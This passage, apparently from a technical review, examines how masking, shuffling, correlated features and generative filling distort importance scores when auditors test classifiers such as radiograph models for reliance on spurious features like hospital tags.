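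In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly reported a tumour in a brain scan, and still did so after they blacked out part of the relevant area. When they blacked out irrelevant areas instead, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion score would have attributed the diagnosis to those irrelevant areas.

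They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs:

bias = Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

p_c is the share of unmasked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share for masked inputs. If a model classifies half of all scans as healthy without masking and 90% as healthy after random masking, the bias is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The bias is 0 if masking leaves the share of each class unchanged.

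This figure can indicate bias, but a low value does not show that a method is unbiased. If masking turned ten tumour predictions into healthy ones and ten healthy predictions into tumour ones, the share of each class would stay the same and the bias would be 0. A high value is also ambiguous, because a mask that hides the tumour should make "healthy" predictions more common. Sridhar and colleagues address this ambiguity by showing that the shift persists when they avoid masking the centre of the scan, where the tumour is most likely to be.

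The damage generally grows with the share of the input that is missing, so covering one small tag should be safer than hiding a random half of the input, as LIME does. But even a small cover is not always safe, since the flat patch in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's radiographs itself drew attention. Sridhar and colleagues also mention the risk that a dishonest developer can exploit missingness bias with a model that uses race or gender on ordinary inputs but not on the strange ones that only auditors produce.

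### Choosing a better replacement value

A less conspicuous mask may not remove the bias. Jain and colleagues repeated their tests with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly tell what many fully blurred photographs showed, so the network probably could too.

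Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five replacements for hidden patches: the average colour, a colour sampled from the same image, a patch from another training image, the output of a simple program that extends the surrounding pixels, and the output of a diffusion model. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning noise into a picture, can fill a hole so that the result looks natural. For each replacement, they hid randomly chosen patches, recorded the probability the network still assigned to its original answer, and averaged it as more of the image was hidden.

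The choice of replacement affected this score more than any other factor tested. It typically moved the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. The diffusion model preserved the original answer best, and it affected a vision transformer in much the same way as dropping tokens, even in the network's internal activity. Since the two techniques have almost nothing in common, their similar effects are some evidence that both come close to a neutral removal.

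Patches from other photographs did badly, even though every patch was a piece of a real photograph, because a patch of duck placed in a picture of a dog is evidence for "duck". Diffusion models can cause the same problem, since what they paint into a large hole may belong to another category. An auditor could average over several fillings, but this would take several times as much computation.

People are poor judges of which masks are harmless. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. One model's confidence fell quickly when patches of uniform colour covered the image. The other, whose training had included heavily altered pictures, still recognised the object from what was left. A mask that is a fair test of one network can therefore be unfair for another with the same architecture.

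The replacement also affects which importance method appears best. Researchers often compare methods by removing the features each one ranks highest and measuring how fast the prediction changes. Blücher and colleagues ran this test under 40 combinations of replacement, patch number and network, and obtained 17 different rankings of the methods. When they removed the lowest-ranked features first, they obtained 23. A researcher could therefore look for a combination that favors a particular method. Combining the two removal orders into one score reduced the number of rankings to 7.

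Realistic filling can also restore the very feature being tested, a subtler fault that these tests would not reveal. According to Covert and colleagues, a perfect generative model draws the missing part from the values that tend to occur with the rest of the image. (Conditional permutation does roughly the same for tables.) They regard this as the most principled way to remove a feature, because only such replacements are consistent with the laws of probability and the actual distribution of the data. But if a radiograph's exposure shows that it comes from Mount Sinai, and all of Mount Sinai's radiographs carry a tag, a perfect generator trained on those radiographs would paint the tag back in after an auditor removed it. The output would not change, so the auditor would conclude that the network ignores the tag. The filling would pass the test by Blücher and colleagues, because the network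 kept its original answer.

An auditor should therefore check that the feature is gone from the filled images, and apply the same filling to images that never had the feature. If the output changes there too, the filling itself is causing a change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi made a similar comparison by painting tissue texture over the corner of each radiograph. The weight their network component gave the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in images where the component had focused on the corner, and barely changed (a factor of 0.99) in the others. This suggests that the filling was harmless, but the control is imperfect because they sorted the images by where the component had focused, not by whether the corner contained text.

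### Training with masks and removing tokens

If a network makes errors on masked images because its training data contained none, developers can add some. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet with half of the squares blacked out, and its LIME explanations then clearly outperformed random ones.

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, blacked out random pixels and small squares in about half of the training batches. They then tested two versions of integrated gradients, which derives scores from the network's sensitivity to its inputs. One version kept the signs of the scores, so that a pixel could count against the predicted class, and the other discarded them. On a network trained in the usual way to recognise dishes of food, the version without signs did better in a removal test (22.6 against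 11.6, where random scores get 0). On the network trained with masks, the version with signs did better (67.7 against 29.4), and removing pixels with negative scores raised the network's confidence, as it should. The ordinary network's reaction to the masks had apparently hidden this effect.

Training with masks modestly reduced accuracy, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on the food photographs. A more serious limit is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose a hospital already uses a network that relies on tags. If an auditor trains a copy with masks, the masks will often hide the tag, which encourages the copy to learn more from the lungs. Even if the auditor then finds that the copy doesn't depend on the tag, the hospital's network may still depend on it. The method makes sense for developers who train with masks from the start and deploy the model they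 test.

Token removal avoids retraining, and in the experiments by Jain and colleagues the transformer behaved much the same with or without retraining. But part of token removal's advantage came from the type of network. The transformer showed more bias when they blacked out squares than when they dropped tokens, though still much less than the ResNet.

Later results on medical data are less encouraging. On one of three medical image collections, Sridhar and colleagues found that a transformer altered to ignore the missing squares had a bias of 0.150, only slightly lower than the 0.170 with black squares. A network that can run with tokens missing has not necessarily learned what to predict without them. The same caution applies to tabular models with built-in support for blank entries. Using that support increased the bias on two sets of medical records, and on one of them the bias more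 than doubled, from 0.102 to 0.213.

Dropping tokens also requires access to the network's internals, which many commercial systems do not offer. Auditors cannot use this method on convolutional networks, which have no tokens.

### Correcting the output afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair, MCal, that needs much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and corrects the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. If z is the list of raw scores, the corrected list is Wz + b, where W is a table of numbers and b is a list. The method fits W and b on pairs of masked and unmasked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the network's original prediction for the unmasked one. With two classes, there are only six numbers to fit. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, the researchers recommend a separate correction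 for each level of masking.

In the simplest case, masking lowers the raw score for "tumour" by 2 whatever part of the image it hides, and MCal adds 2 back. On the image collection where altering the transformer had barely helped, MCal cut the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling the masked areas with the average colour instead of black cut it only to 0.097. Retraining with masks did better than MCal on the brain scans, but MCal often matched or beat retraining elsewhere, and MCal did not reduce accuracy on the medical data. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, meaning that masking distorts the final scores but the model still recognises what remains in the image.

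That may be right for the average shift, but the fitting procedure causes a problem for audits of spurious features. It treats every change in prediction under masking as an error to correct. If a network relies on a tag, hiding the tag should change its prediction, and the correction learns to reverse that change along with the unwanted ones. The correction cannot single out the tag, because it receives only the class scores and not which region is masked, but it could still weaken the signal the auditor is looking for. Sridhar and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP gave better rankings on corrected models, judging a ranking by whether its top features were enough to maintain the model's confidence. They did not try the correction on a model with a known spurious feature, which would be the relevant test here. The scores also describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the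 original that a hospital might keep using.

### Shuffling a concept through generated images

Masks cannot cover features that have no location in an image, such as a patient's age or sex. Shuffling pixels among images does not help either, because a pixel in one photograph does not correspond to any particular pixel in another.

*DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) applies permutation importance to such features by shuffling captions instead of pixels. Each original image has a caption listing its contents, such as "2 person, 1 couch". A diffusion model generates a new image from each caption, and the classifier's performance on these images is the baseline. The researchers then shuffle one concept among the captions, for instance by moving the couches to other scenes, generate the images again and measure how far performance falls. Both sets of images are generated, so any general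 oddness in them affects both measurements.

The method needs captions that mention the concept, a generator whose images the classifier can classify well, and edits that change one concept without changing the others. Jabbour and colleagues check the second requirement by comparing the classifier's performance on real and generated images. For the third, they use a separate network to detect each concept. Its output should change only for the concept they shuffled.

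DEPICT was tested on classifiers built to compute a weighted sum of named concepts, so the true importance of each concept was known. On pictures of coloured shapes, DEPICT's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true importance, and LIME's had 0.73. For 15 classifiers trained on data in which one object, such as a couch, always accompanied the label, the correlations were 0.73 for DEPICT and 0.15 for LIME. The comparison may be unfair to LIME, because its maps had to be converted into scores by measuring their overlap with the outline of each object.

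DEPICT did much worse on six ordinary scene classifiers with no such arrangement. Its correlation was 0.35, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 0.27 for LIME. For three of the six classifiers, the generated images failed the comparison with real ones. These classifiers are closer to what an auditor would meet in practice, so the high scores on the simpler tasks probably overstate what DEPICT can currently do.

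Jabbour and colleagues trained three networks to detect pneumonia on radiographs selected so that the diagnosis always coincided with the patient's age group, sex or body mass index. On generated radiographs, shuffling sex reduced the AUC of the network trained to depend on it from 1.00 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.59 for age and from 0.97 to 0.70 for body mass index. But the shuffles also changed how well the checking network could detect other findings, including cloudy areas in the lungs. Part of the drop could therefore come from changes to the lungs, even though these networks certainly used the shuffled features. In a real audit, where nobody knows in advance which features the model uses, the same result would not be conclusive evidence that it relied on the shuffled feature.

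To test a hospital tag with DEPICT, an auditor would first have to add the tag to the captions, because radiology reports describe the patient rather than the tag.

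## How correlated features mislead importance scores

Premise 3 is that correlated features neither distort a score nor stand in for the removed feature, but both parts can be false. Shuffling a feature that is correlated with others creates unfamiliar inputs, which often inflate its score. A second feature that carries the same information can also hide the model's reliance on the removed one. The usual remedies for inflation tend to hide even more of that reliance.

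When features are correlated, standard importance scores for the same feature can differ widely. Suppose two columns of a table, x1 and x2, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A model computes f = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, and the label is y = f + noise, where the noise is independent of both columns. The model relies equally on x1 and x2, but three standard ways of scoring x2 give 0.5, 0.095 and 0.0475. Shuffling both columns together gives 1.9.

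### Shuffling and extrapolation

Permutation importance replaces each example's x2 with a value x2′ from another example. The new value is independent of x1 and changes the prediction by 0.5(x2′ − x2). Because the noise is unrelated to this change, the squared error rises on average by the mean square of the change. The difference between two independent values with variance 1 has variance 2, so the rise is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The correlation of 0.9 does not affect this result. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* points out that a feature's permutation score need not approach 0 as its correlation with another feature approaches 1.

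Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove that for every linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature raises the squared error by an expected 2β² times the feature's variance, where β is the model's weight on that feature. Permutation importance therefore ranks features with the same variance by the size of their weights, however correlated they are.

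Their simulation shows that more flexible models do not behave as well. They generated ten features with values between 0 and 1, and a label equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. In one version all the features were independent, and in the other x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 observations, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated this 50 times.

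All three kinds of model gave the correct ranking when the features were independent, but only the linear models did when x1 and x2 were correlated. The forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five had the same weight in the true formula, and often above x9, which had a larger weight. In a further test, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

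Correlated features mislead importance scores because shuffling one of them makes the model extrapolate, or predict for inputs outside the region covered by the training data. Hooker and Mentch illustrate this with a label that depends only on x1 and an irrelevant feature x2 whose correlation with x1 is 0.9. On a plot of x1 against x2, the training examples lie in a band along the diagonal. Shuffling x2 scatters them over the whole square, including the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, which had no training examples.

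A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average label of the training examples in each box. A box that covers the empty corner has to stretch to the diagonal band to contain any examples. In some trees it reaches examples with high x1, and in others it reaches examples with low x2, which also have low x1 and therefore low labels. The forest averages many trees, so its prediction falls as x2 falls, although x2 has no effect on the label. By contrast, a hundred neural networks made similar predictions near the band but increasingly different ones away from it, so a single network's score could be badly wrong in a way that the average would not show.

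Some shuffled inputs are impossible, not just rare. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling a pregnancy column in a table that also records sex produces pregnant men. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes telescope data in which one column is the logarithm of a second column divided by the product of two others. Shuffling any of the four produces records in which that formula no longer holds.

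Later experiments suggest that extrapolation is less predictable in neural networks than in forests. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. The forests' scores for x1 and x2 were again too high, but the networks' scores stayed close to those for independent features.

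In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) trained 100 networks, each on 200 examples with two highly correlated features that contributed about equally to the label. On average, permutation importance correctly scored the two features about equally, but in the most extreme case, one network's scores were 0.201 and 0.930. An auditor has only one network to examine, so its scores could be misleading even if the average over many networks is correct.

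With 10,000 examples and four features, permutation scores matched the true pattern for the network but not for a random forest, even though the two models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The forest's score was too low for one of two correlated features (1.865) and too high for the other (2.007), which reversed their true order. Extrapolation can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, even when a model performs well on ordinary test data.

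The errors can also be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interaction terms to Boston-area house prices, and it predicted new prices well. Shuffling a zoning variable freely gave it an importance of about 220, but allowing only plausible values gave it about 0.72. SHAP has the same weakness because it also runs the model on mixtures of different examples. For a house with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the local tax rate. One of the mixtures used to calculate that figure had a predicted price of about −1,000.

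### When an inflated score is still a warning

Most of these researchers call a score inflated when it overstates the feature's role in the process that produced the labels. In an audit of reliance, the standard is instead the feature's effect on the model's output. In Hooker and Mentch's example, x2 is irrelevant to the label, but the forest's output changes when x2 changes and x1 stays fixed. By the strict definition, the forest relies on x2, even if only for inputs that the training data did not cover.

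The same ambiguity affects a proof in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023). The paper considers a feature that is correlated with the other features but adds no information about the label beyond theirs. In a linear model, the feature's permutation importance does not shrink to zero however large the test set becomes, so the paper concludes that permutation produces false positives. But in its formula, the score is proportional to the weight that the trained model gave the feature, so the score would be zero if the model ignored the feature. A nonzero score is a false positive for a biologist looking for markers of a disease, but for an auditor it is correct evidence that the model uses the feature, though perhaps very little.

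*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* also argues that whether "bias" is the right word depends on the application. In genetics, for example, a marker correlated with the functional variant can help researchers locate that variant, so a high score for the marker may be useful.

When testing for a spurious feature, how much the unusual inputs created by shuffling matter depends largely on whether they could occur in practice. For example, a radiograph with a hospital tag and clear lungs may be rare in the training data but common at another hospital. If the model classifies it as pneumonia, that is a real danger. Extrapolation is therefore a good reason to distrust the size and ranking of importance scores, but it does not by itself show that a warning about a spurious feature is false. The auditor should check which shuffled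 inputs changed the output and whether the model could ever receive them.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) tests for extrapolation directly in random forests. It shuffles a column, measures how far each altered example lies from the training examples that determine its prediction, and compares this distance with the distance after shuffling an added column of random numbers. In the paper's simulations, the test flagged strongly correlated features, but it became less sensitive as the number of features rose towards 250, because distances between examples become more alike as features are added. The test also does not carry over directly to neural networks, because their predictions are not averages over an identifiable set of training examples.

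### How a duplicate hides a feature

Suppose s records whether a radiograph has a tag and c records whether it has a cloudy patch, each as 0 or 1. In the training data, s and c are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The model computes max(s, c), which is 1 if either feature is 1.

Setting only s or only c to 0 does not change the output, because the other feature keeps its original value. Shuffling s changes the output only when c is 0 and the new value of s is 1, which happens in a quarter of cases. Conditional permutation replaces a feature only with values that are plausible given the others. It also leaves the output unchanged, because the only plausible value of s is its current one. Setting both features to 0 changes the output for the half of examples where both were 1.

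Three other models would give the same outputs on the training data: one that copies s, one that copies c, and one that computes min(s, c), which is 1 only if both features are 1. The table shows the share of outputs that each test would change.

| Model | Set s to 0 | Shuffle s | Permute s conditionally | Set both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| c | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
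| max(s, c) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| min(s, c) | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

Only shuffling gives zero for the model that ignores the tag and a positive score for the three that use it. Its results also predict the models' errors at a hospital where the tag appears on half of the radiographs of both ill and healthy patients. If the correct diagnosis is c, the four models would be wrong for 50%, 0%, 25% and 25% of patients there. Shuffling works in this example because it creates combinations that the training data lacked.

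With more duplicates, shuffling can fail too. If three features are always equal and a model takes a majority vote among them, shuffling any one of them does not change the model's output, because the other two outvote it. An auditor who tested the three separately would conclude that the model used none of them.

This kind of masking also occurs in real data. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Bradley Efron's study of gene activity in prostate cancer, in which features could seem unimportant because different combinations of them supported the same prediction.

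### Conditional permutation

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes the best-known remedy for extrapolation. It groups examples with similar values of the correlated features and shuffles only within each group. In the Gaussian example, an auditor would sort the rows into narrow bins by x1 and shuffle x2 inside each bin, so a high x2 would never end up beside a low x1.

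Chamma and colleagues use a version that works with deep networks. They use a random forest to predict the suspect feature from the others, and split each of its values into the prediction and a remainder. They then shuffle the remainders among the examples and add them back to the predictions.

In the Gaussian example, the best prediction of x2 from x1 is 0.9x1, which leaves a remainder e with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Shuffling replaces e with an independent e′, so the model's prediction changes by 0.5(e′ − e) and the squared error rises by 0.25 × 2 × 0.19 = 0.095. Zhu and Apley give the general formula for a linear model with features of variance 1 as 2β²(1 − ρ²), where β is the feature's weight and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the score for x2 would be only about 0.01, although the model's weight on x2 would still be 0.5.

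Chamma and colleagues compared ordinary and conditional permutation on deep networks, using 300 examples and 100 features in correlated blocks. At a nominal error rate of 5%, ordinary permutation declared irrelevant features important more than 5% of the time as the correlation increased, while conditional permutation stayed within that rate. The two methods ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones about equally well, so conditional permutation's advantage was in deciding which scores differed from zero.

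The result also depends on how strictly the program conditions on the other features. Strobl and colleagues simulated twelve features, four of them with mutual correlations of 0.9. With their method, correlated and uncorrelated features with equally large weights received almost equal scores. Strict conditioning should have lowered the correlated features' scores much further, so the scores were probably this close because the groups were coarse. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, let the user choose the strictness by setting a threshold. Two auditors who set different thresholds could therefore get different scores for the same model.

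### Why a conditional score can miss a spurious feature

Strobl and colleagues explain the hypothesis that each kind of permutation importance tests. Ordinary permutation importance should be zero if the feature is independent of both the label and the other features. Conditional permutation importance should be zero if the feature is independent of the label once the other features are known. Many spurious features satisfy this second condition, which doesn't depend on what the model uses.

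Suppose x1 is now the true sign of disease, x2 is a spurious feature, and the label is y = x1. The correlation between x1 and x2 is still 0.9, and the trained model is f = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, perhaps because x2 was easier to learn. On data like the training set, the mean squared error is the average of (0.5x1 − 0.5x2)², which is 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.05. At a hospital where x2 is unrelated to x1, the error is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, ten times as high.

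Ordinary shuffling reproduces the conditions at the second hospital and gives x2 a score of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Conditional permutation gives x2 a score of exactly 0. It replaces x2 with a value that has the same relationship to x1 as the original, and the label depends only on x1, so the average error stays at 0.05.

If the legitimate features already contain everything the spurious feature reveals about the label, perfect conditional permutation leaves any model's average error unchanged, even if the model uses only the spurious feature. A conditional score of zero for such a feature therefore doesn't show that the model ignores it.

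In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish two senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The prediction function may ignore it, or it may add no information about the label once the other features are known. They prove that the two senses coincide in an idealized setting where the function determines the label exactly, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions hold. The example above violates the first requirement because the model's function is not the one that produced the label, and the second because s and c are duplicates.

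Measuring changes in the output instead of the error solves part of the problem. In the example with y = x1, conditional permutation changes the output by 0.5(e′ − e), which has a mean square of 0.095, so the auditor can see the reliance. But this mean square also shrinks to zero as x2 becomes an exact copy of x1. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that two very highly correlated features both receive a conditional importance of zero, and they attribute this to the definition of conditional importance rather than to their procedure. *MCIR* (2026) proposes a related score based on information theory and notes that this score cannot distinguish an original feature from its exact duplicate without further knowledge of how the data arose.

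Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining over ordinary permutation, while Zhu and Apley reply that underestimating importance is just as concerning as extrapolation. In an audit, which error matters more depends on the result. If replacing a tag with plausible alternatives often changes the output, that is stronger evidence that the model relies on the tag than a change under ordinary shuffling, because impossible inputs cannot explain it. If the output doesn't change, the model may ignore the tag, or the tag may be too predictable from the rest of the image for the test to detect reliance on it.

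### Refitting the model

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to delete the feature, train a new model and compare the errors. In the original Gaussian example, where y = f + noise, the best model without x2 estimates x2 from x1. Since x2 is 0.9x1 plus the remainder e, this model is 0.5x1 + 0.45x1 = 0.95x1. This leaves out only 0.5e, so the squared error rises by 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.0475.

This is half the conditional score, because the new model only leaves e out, while conditional permutation also inserts the wrong remainder e′. Hooker and Mentch prove that the ratio of 2 holds approximately for linear models in general. They call the reduction in both scores the compensation effect. An auditor can correct for it by dividing the score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. Here 0.095 / 0.19 gives back 0.5. The correction is exact only for linear models,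 and for exact duplicates it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Refitting without a feature shows whether developers need to collect it, but not whether the existing model uses it. If y = x1, deleting the spurious x2 and retraining would lower the squared error from 0.05 to 0. x2 would then score −0.05, even though the existing model gives it half the weight. The result would justify replacing that model, but someone who read the score as a measure of reliance would approve a model that fails at the next hospital.

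In an example with real data, Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals, and temperature ranked high on the usual permutation measure. When they shuffled the temperature values before training a new forest, temperature ranked low, presumably because other columns, such as the season, contain much of the same information. The first forest may still have used temperature heavily, even though the new one didn't need it.

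Averaging a feature's importance over different sets of other features avoids the extreme answers, but the result still describes the data rather than the hospital's network. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines marginal importance as the improvement from using one feature instead of a constant, and conditional importance as the improvement from adding that feature to all the others. In the original example, x2 alone reduces the squared error by 0.95² = 0.9025, and adding it to x1 reduces the error by 0.0475. The Shapley value, which averages the improvement over both orders of adding the features, is 0.475 for each feature. These figures are for the best possible model on each set of features, so they would be the same even if the hospital's network ignored x2.

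### Permuting groups together

An auditor can measure how much the model uses two correlated features in total by shuffling them together, so that each row receives both x1 and x2 from the same other row. This keeps the combinations that occur in the data. The variance of f is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the predictions before and after the shuffle are independent, so the squared error rises by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9.

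The joint score is almost twice the sum of the two separate scores (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), because when an auditor shuffles only one column, the other still carries much of the same information. For the joint score, the auditor must shuffle both columns in the same order. Shuffling them in different orders would raise the error by 1.45 and would again create rows with unnatural combinations.

The four results for the Gaussian example answer different questions:

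| Procedure | Rise in squared error | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Permute x2 | 0.5 | How much worse would this model do if x2 were unrelated to x1 and the label? |
| Permute x2 conditionally | 0.095 | How much does this model gain from the part of x2 that x1 does not predict? |
| Refit without x2 | 0.0475 | How much accuracy would a new model lose without x2? |
| Permute x1 and x2 together | 1.9 | How much does this model depend on the two features combined? |

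Hooker and Mentch think the most reliable check for the compensation effect is to remove or permute pairs of features together and then retrain. They note that scores for single features cannot replace this check. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) extends conditional permutation to groups by shuffling a whole group while preserving its relationship to the other groups. In the paper's simulations, this kept false positives at the intended rate even when the groups were highly correlated with one another. Chamma et al. note that single-feature scores are known to have difficulty with correlations above 0.8, at least in linear models.

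The groups come either from knowledge of the subject or from clustering statistically similar features. In an audit, clustering can hide whether a model relies on a spurious feature. It would group the hospital tag with the cloudy patch that the tag nearly duplicates, so a high score would show only that the model uses at least one of them. In the table of four models, setting both features to 0 changed half of each model's outputs, including those of the model that ignored the tag.

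It makes more sense to group features that would be objectionable for the same reason. An auditor could put the tag, the exposure and the printed text in one group, because each reveals the hospital, and leave out the appearance of the lungs. Shuffling that group would test whether the model uses the hospital of origin, even if any single trace is redundant. The test would still miss any traces the auditor had not listed.

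### Restricted permutations and small steps

Even a conditional permutation can produce impossible values. For example, adding the residual from one row to the predicted age for another may give a negative age. Borgonovo and colleagues propose three methods that keep the altered data closer to the original.

The first method replaces each value with a score based on its rank in the column, so that the column follows a bell curve. It then applies the conditional permutation to these scores and converts them back, which guarantees that every new value lies within the observed range. The second method uses the same rank-based scores to create knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations with the others. The researchers prove that both methods reproduce the original distribution if the features' dependence has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula.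 The ten-feature simulation has this form of dependence, which favours the two methods.

Both methods removed most of the inflation in that simulation, but they were judged against conditional importance. By that standard, the correct score for x1 fell from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when its correlation with x2 rose from 0 to 0.9. That is lower than the 0.0438 for x7, whose weight in the formula is only half as large. The restricted permutations avoid impossible inputs but, like conditional importance itself, tend to give a low score to a feature that others nearly duplicate.

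The third method builds on accumulated local effects (ALE), which Zhu and Apley also use. ALE divides a feature's range into narrow intervals. It moves each example only to the two ends of its own interval, records how much the output changes, and adds up the changes across the range. In the Gaussian example, a small step in x2 always changes the output by half as much. The accumulated effect is therefore a line with slope 0.5, and its variance, which serves as the importance score, is 0.25 at any correlation below 1. The method doesn't create feature combinations far from the data, and it doesn't lower x2's score because x2 is correlated with x1.

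Borgonovo and colleagues derived two indices from this idea. One was far from the correct values and depended on the width of the intervals. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5. This equal ranking doesn't match the researchers' conditional standard, but it matches the equal weights in the formula, which is what someone checking what the model relies on would want.

Small steps suit continuous quantities, such as age or image brightness. A tag is either present or absent, so the only possible step is to add or remove it. If the tag always accompanies the disease in the training data, that step creates a combination the model was not trained on.

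### Pixels and words

Images and text have no predefined list of features, unlike tables, where an auditor can calculate the correlation between every pair of columns to see which might substitute for each other. Neighbouring pixels are usually near-duplicates, so changing one has almost no effect, and a conditional method would restore its value from the surrounding pixels. The auditor therefore has to decide which pixels form a unit, and the score depends on that decision. If a tag covers four patches and each is enough to identify the hospital, removing one patch at a time may produce four scores of zero even if the network relies entirely on the tag.

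Redundant features can also be far apart. To hide the source of a typical radiograph in the study by Zech and colleagues, an auditor would have to cover about 36 of its 49 regions, which would also hide much of the lungs. Testing every pair of regions would take 1,176 runs per image, and each run would still leave at least 34 of the 36 visible. Covering large areas also brings back the problem of networks reacting to the mask.

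In text, the duplicates can be different words with a similar meaning, or properties of the whole text, such as its length. Suppose a classifier of film reviews predicts "negative" when a review contains either a low rating, such as "3/10", or an insulting adjective. If a review contains both, deleting the rating doesn't change the prediction, just as setting s to 0 didn't change max(s, c). The auditor could delete both, but only after noticing that either one is enough to produce the prediction, and a long review may contain a dozen such clues.

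Shuffling words between reviews would break the grammar, so auditors may prefer to have a language model replace the words they remove. But the model may restore the clue, just as an image generator may paint a removed tag back in. In a negative review, the most plausible replacement for "3/10" is another low rating, such as "2/10", so the classifier's output would stay the same even if it depended only on the rating.

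## Experiments with planted spurious features

An auditor usually cannot check an importance score for a real network, because nobody knows which features the network uses. Researchers get around this by planting a spurious feature in the training data. They train one model that uses the feature and another that does not, confirm the difference with a direct test, and then see whether the explanations differ between the two models. If they don't, premise 1 fails for that kind of explanation. Researchers can also test premise 5 by keeping the planted feature secret from the people who read the explanations and seeing whether anyone notices it.

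The best-known experiments with planted spurious features tested gradient-based scores. A few included LIME, but there is very little evidence of this kind about occlusion or permutation importance.

### Making sure that the model uses the feature

A model does not have to use a planted feature if something else also predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), an early test that compared pairs of models. The test relied on the assumption that a network trained to recognise backgrounds would also use a foreground object that correlated with the label, but such a network could do the whole task using only the background.

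Zhou and colleagues remove the alternative. They take photographs of two similar bird species, assign new labels at random, and add a watermark to every photograph that is now "positive". The birds no longer predict anything, so a model that ignores the watermark should be right about half the time. On a test set of 200 photographs, the chance that such a model would reach 95% accuracy is far below one in a trillion. Any model that does reach it must be using the watermark or its absence. (If the watermark always appears along the top edge, an empty top edge is just as informative, so a map that highlights the empty edge is correct. Some earlier tests counted it as an error.)

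Adebayo and colleagues check reliance more directly with a "spurious score". They add the planted signal to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with it, then record the share that move into that class. If adding a hospital tag to 200 hand radiographs moves 180 of them into the class "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The score counts only changed decisions, so a normal model's probabilities may still shift a little when the tag appears.

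### Gradient maps of a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in radiographs of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They tested four ways of turning gradients into a map of the image: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. None of these is a perturbation measure. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image, but it averages the gradients of the noisy copies instead of recording how the output changes.

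The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. Their similarity index is 1 for identical images and, in their own checks, close to 0 for random ones. Each cell below gives the figure for models that used the tag, followed by the figure for models that did not.

| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
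| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

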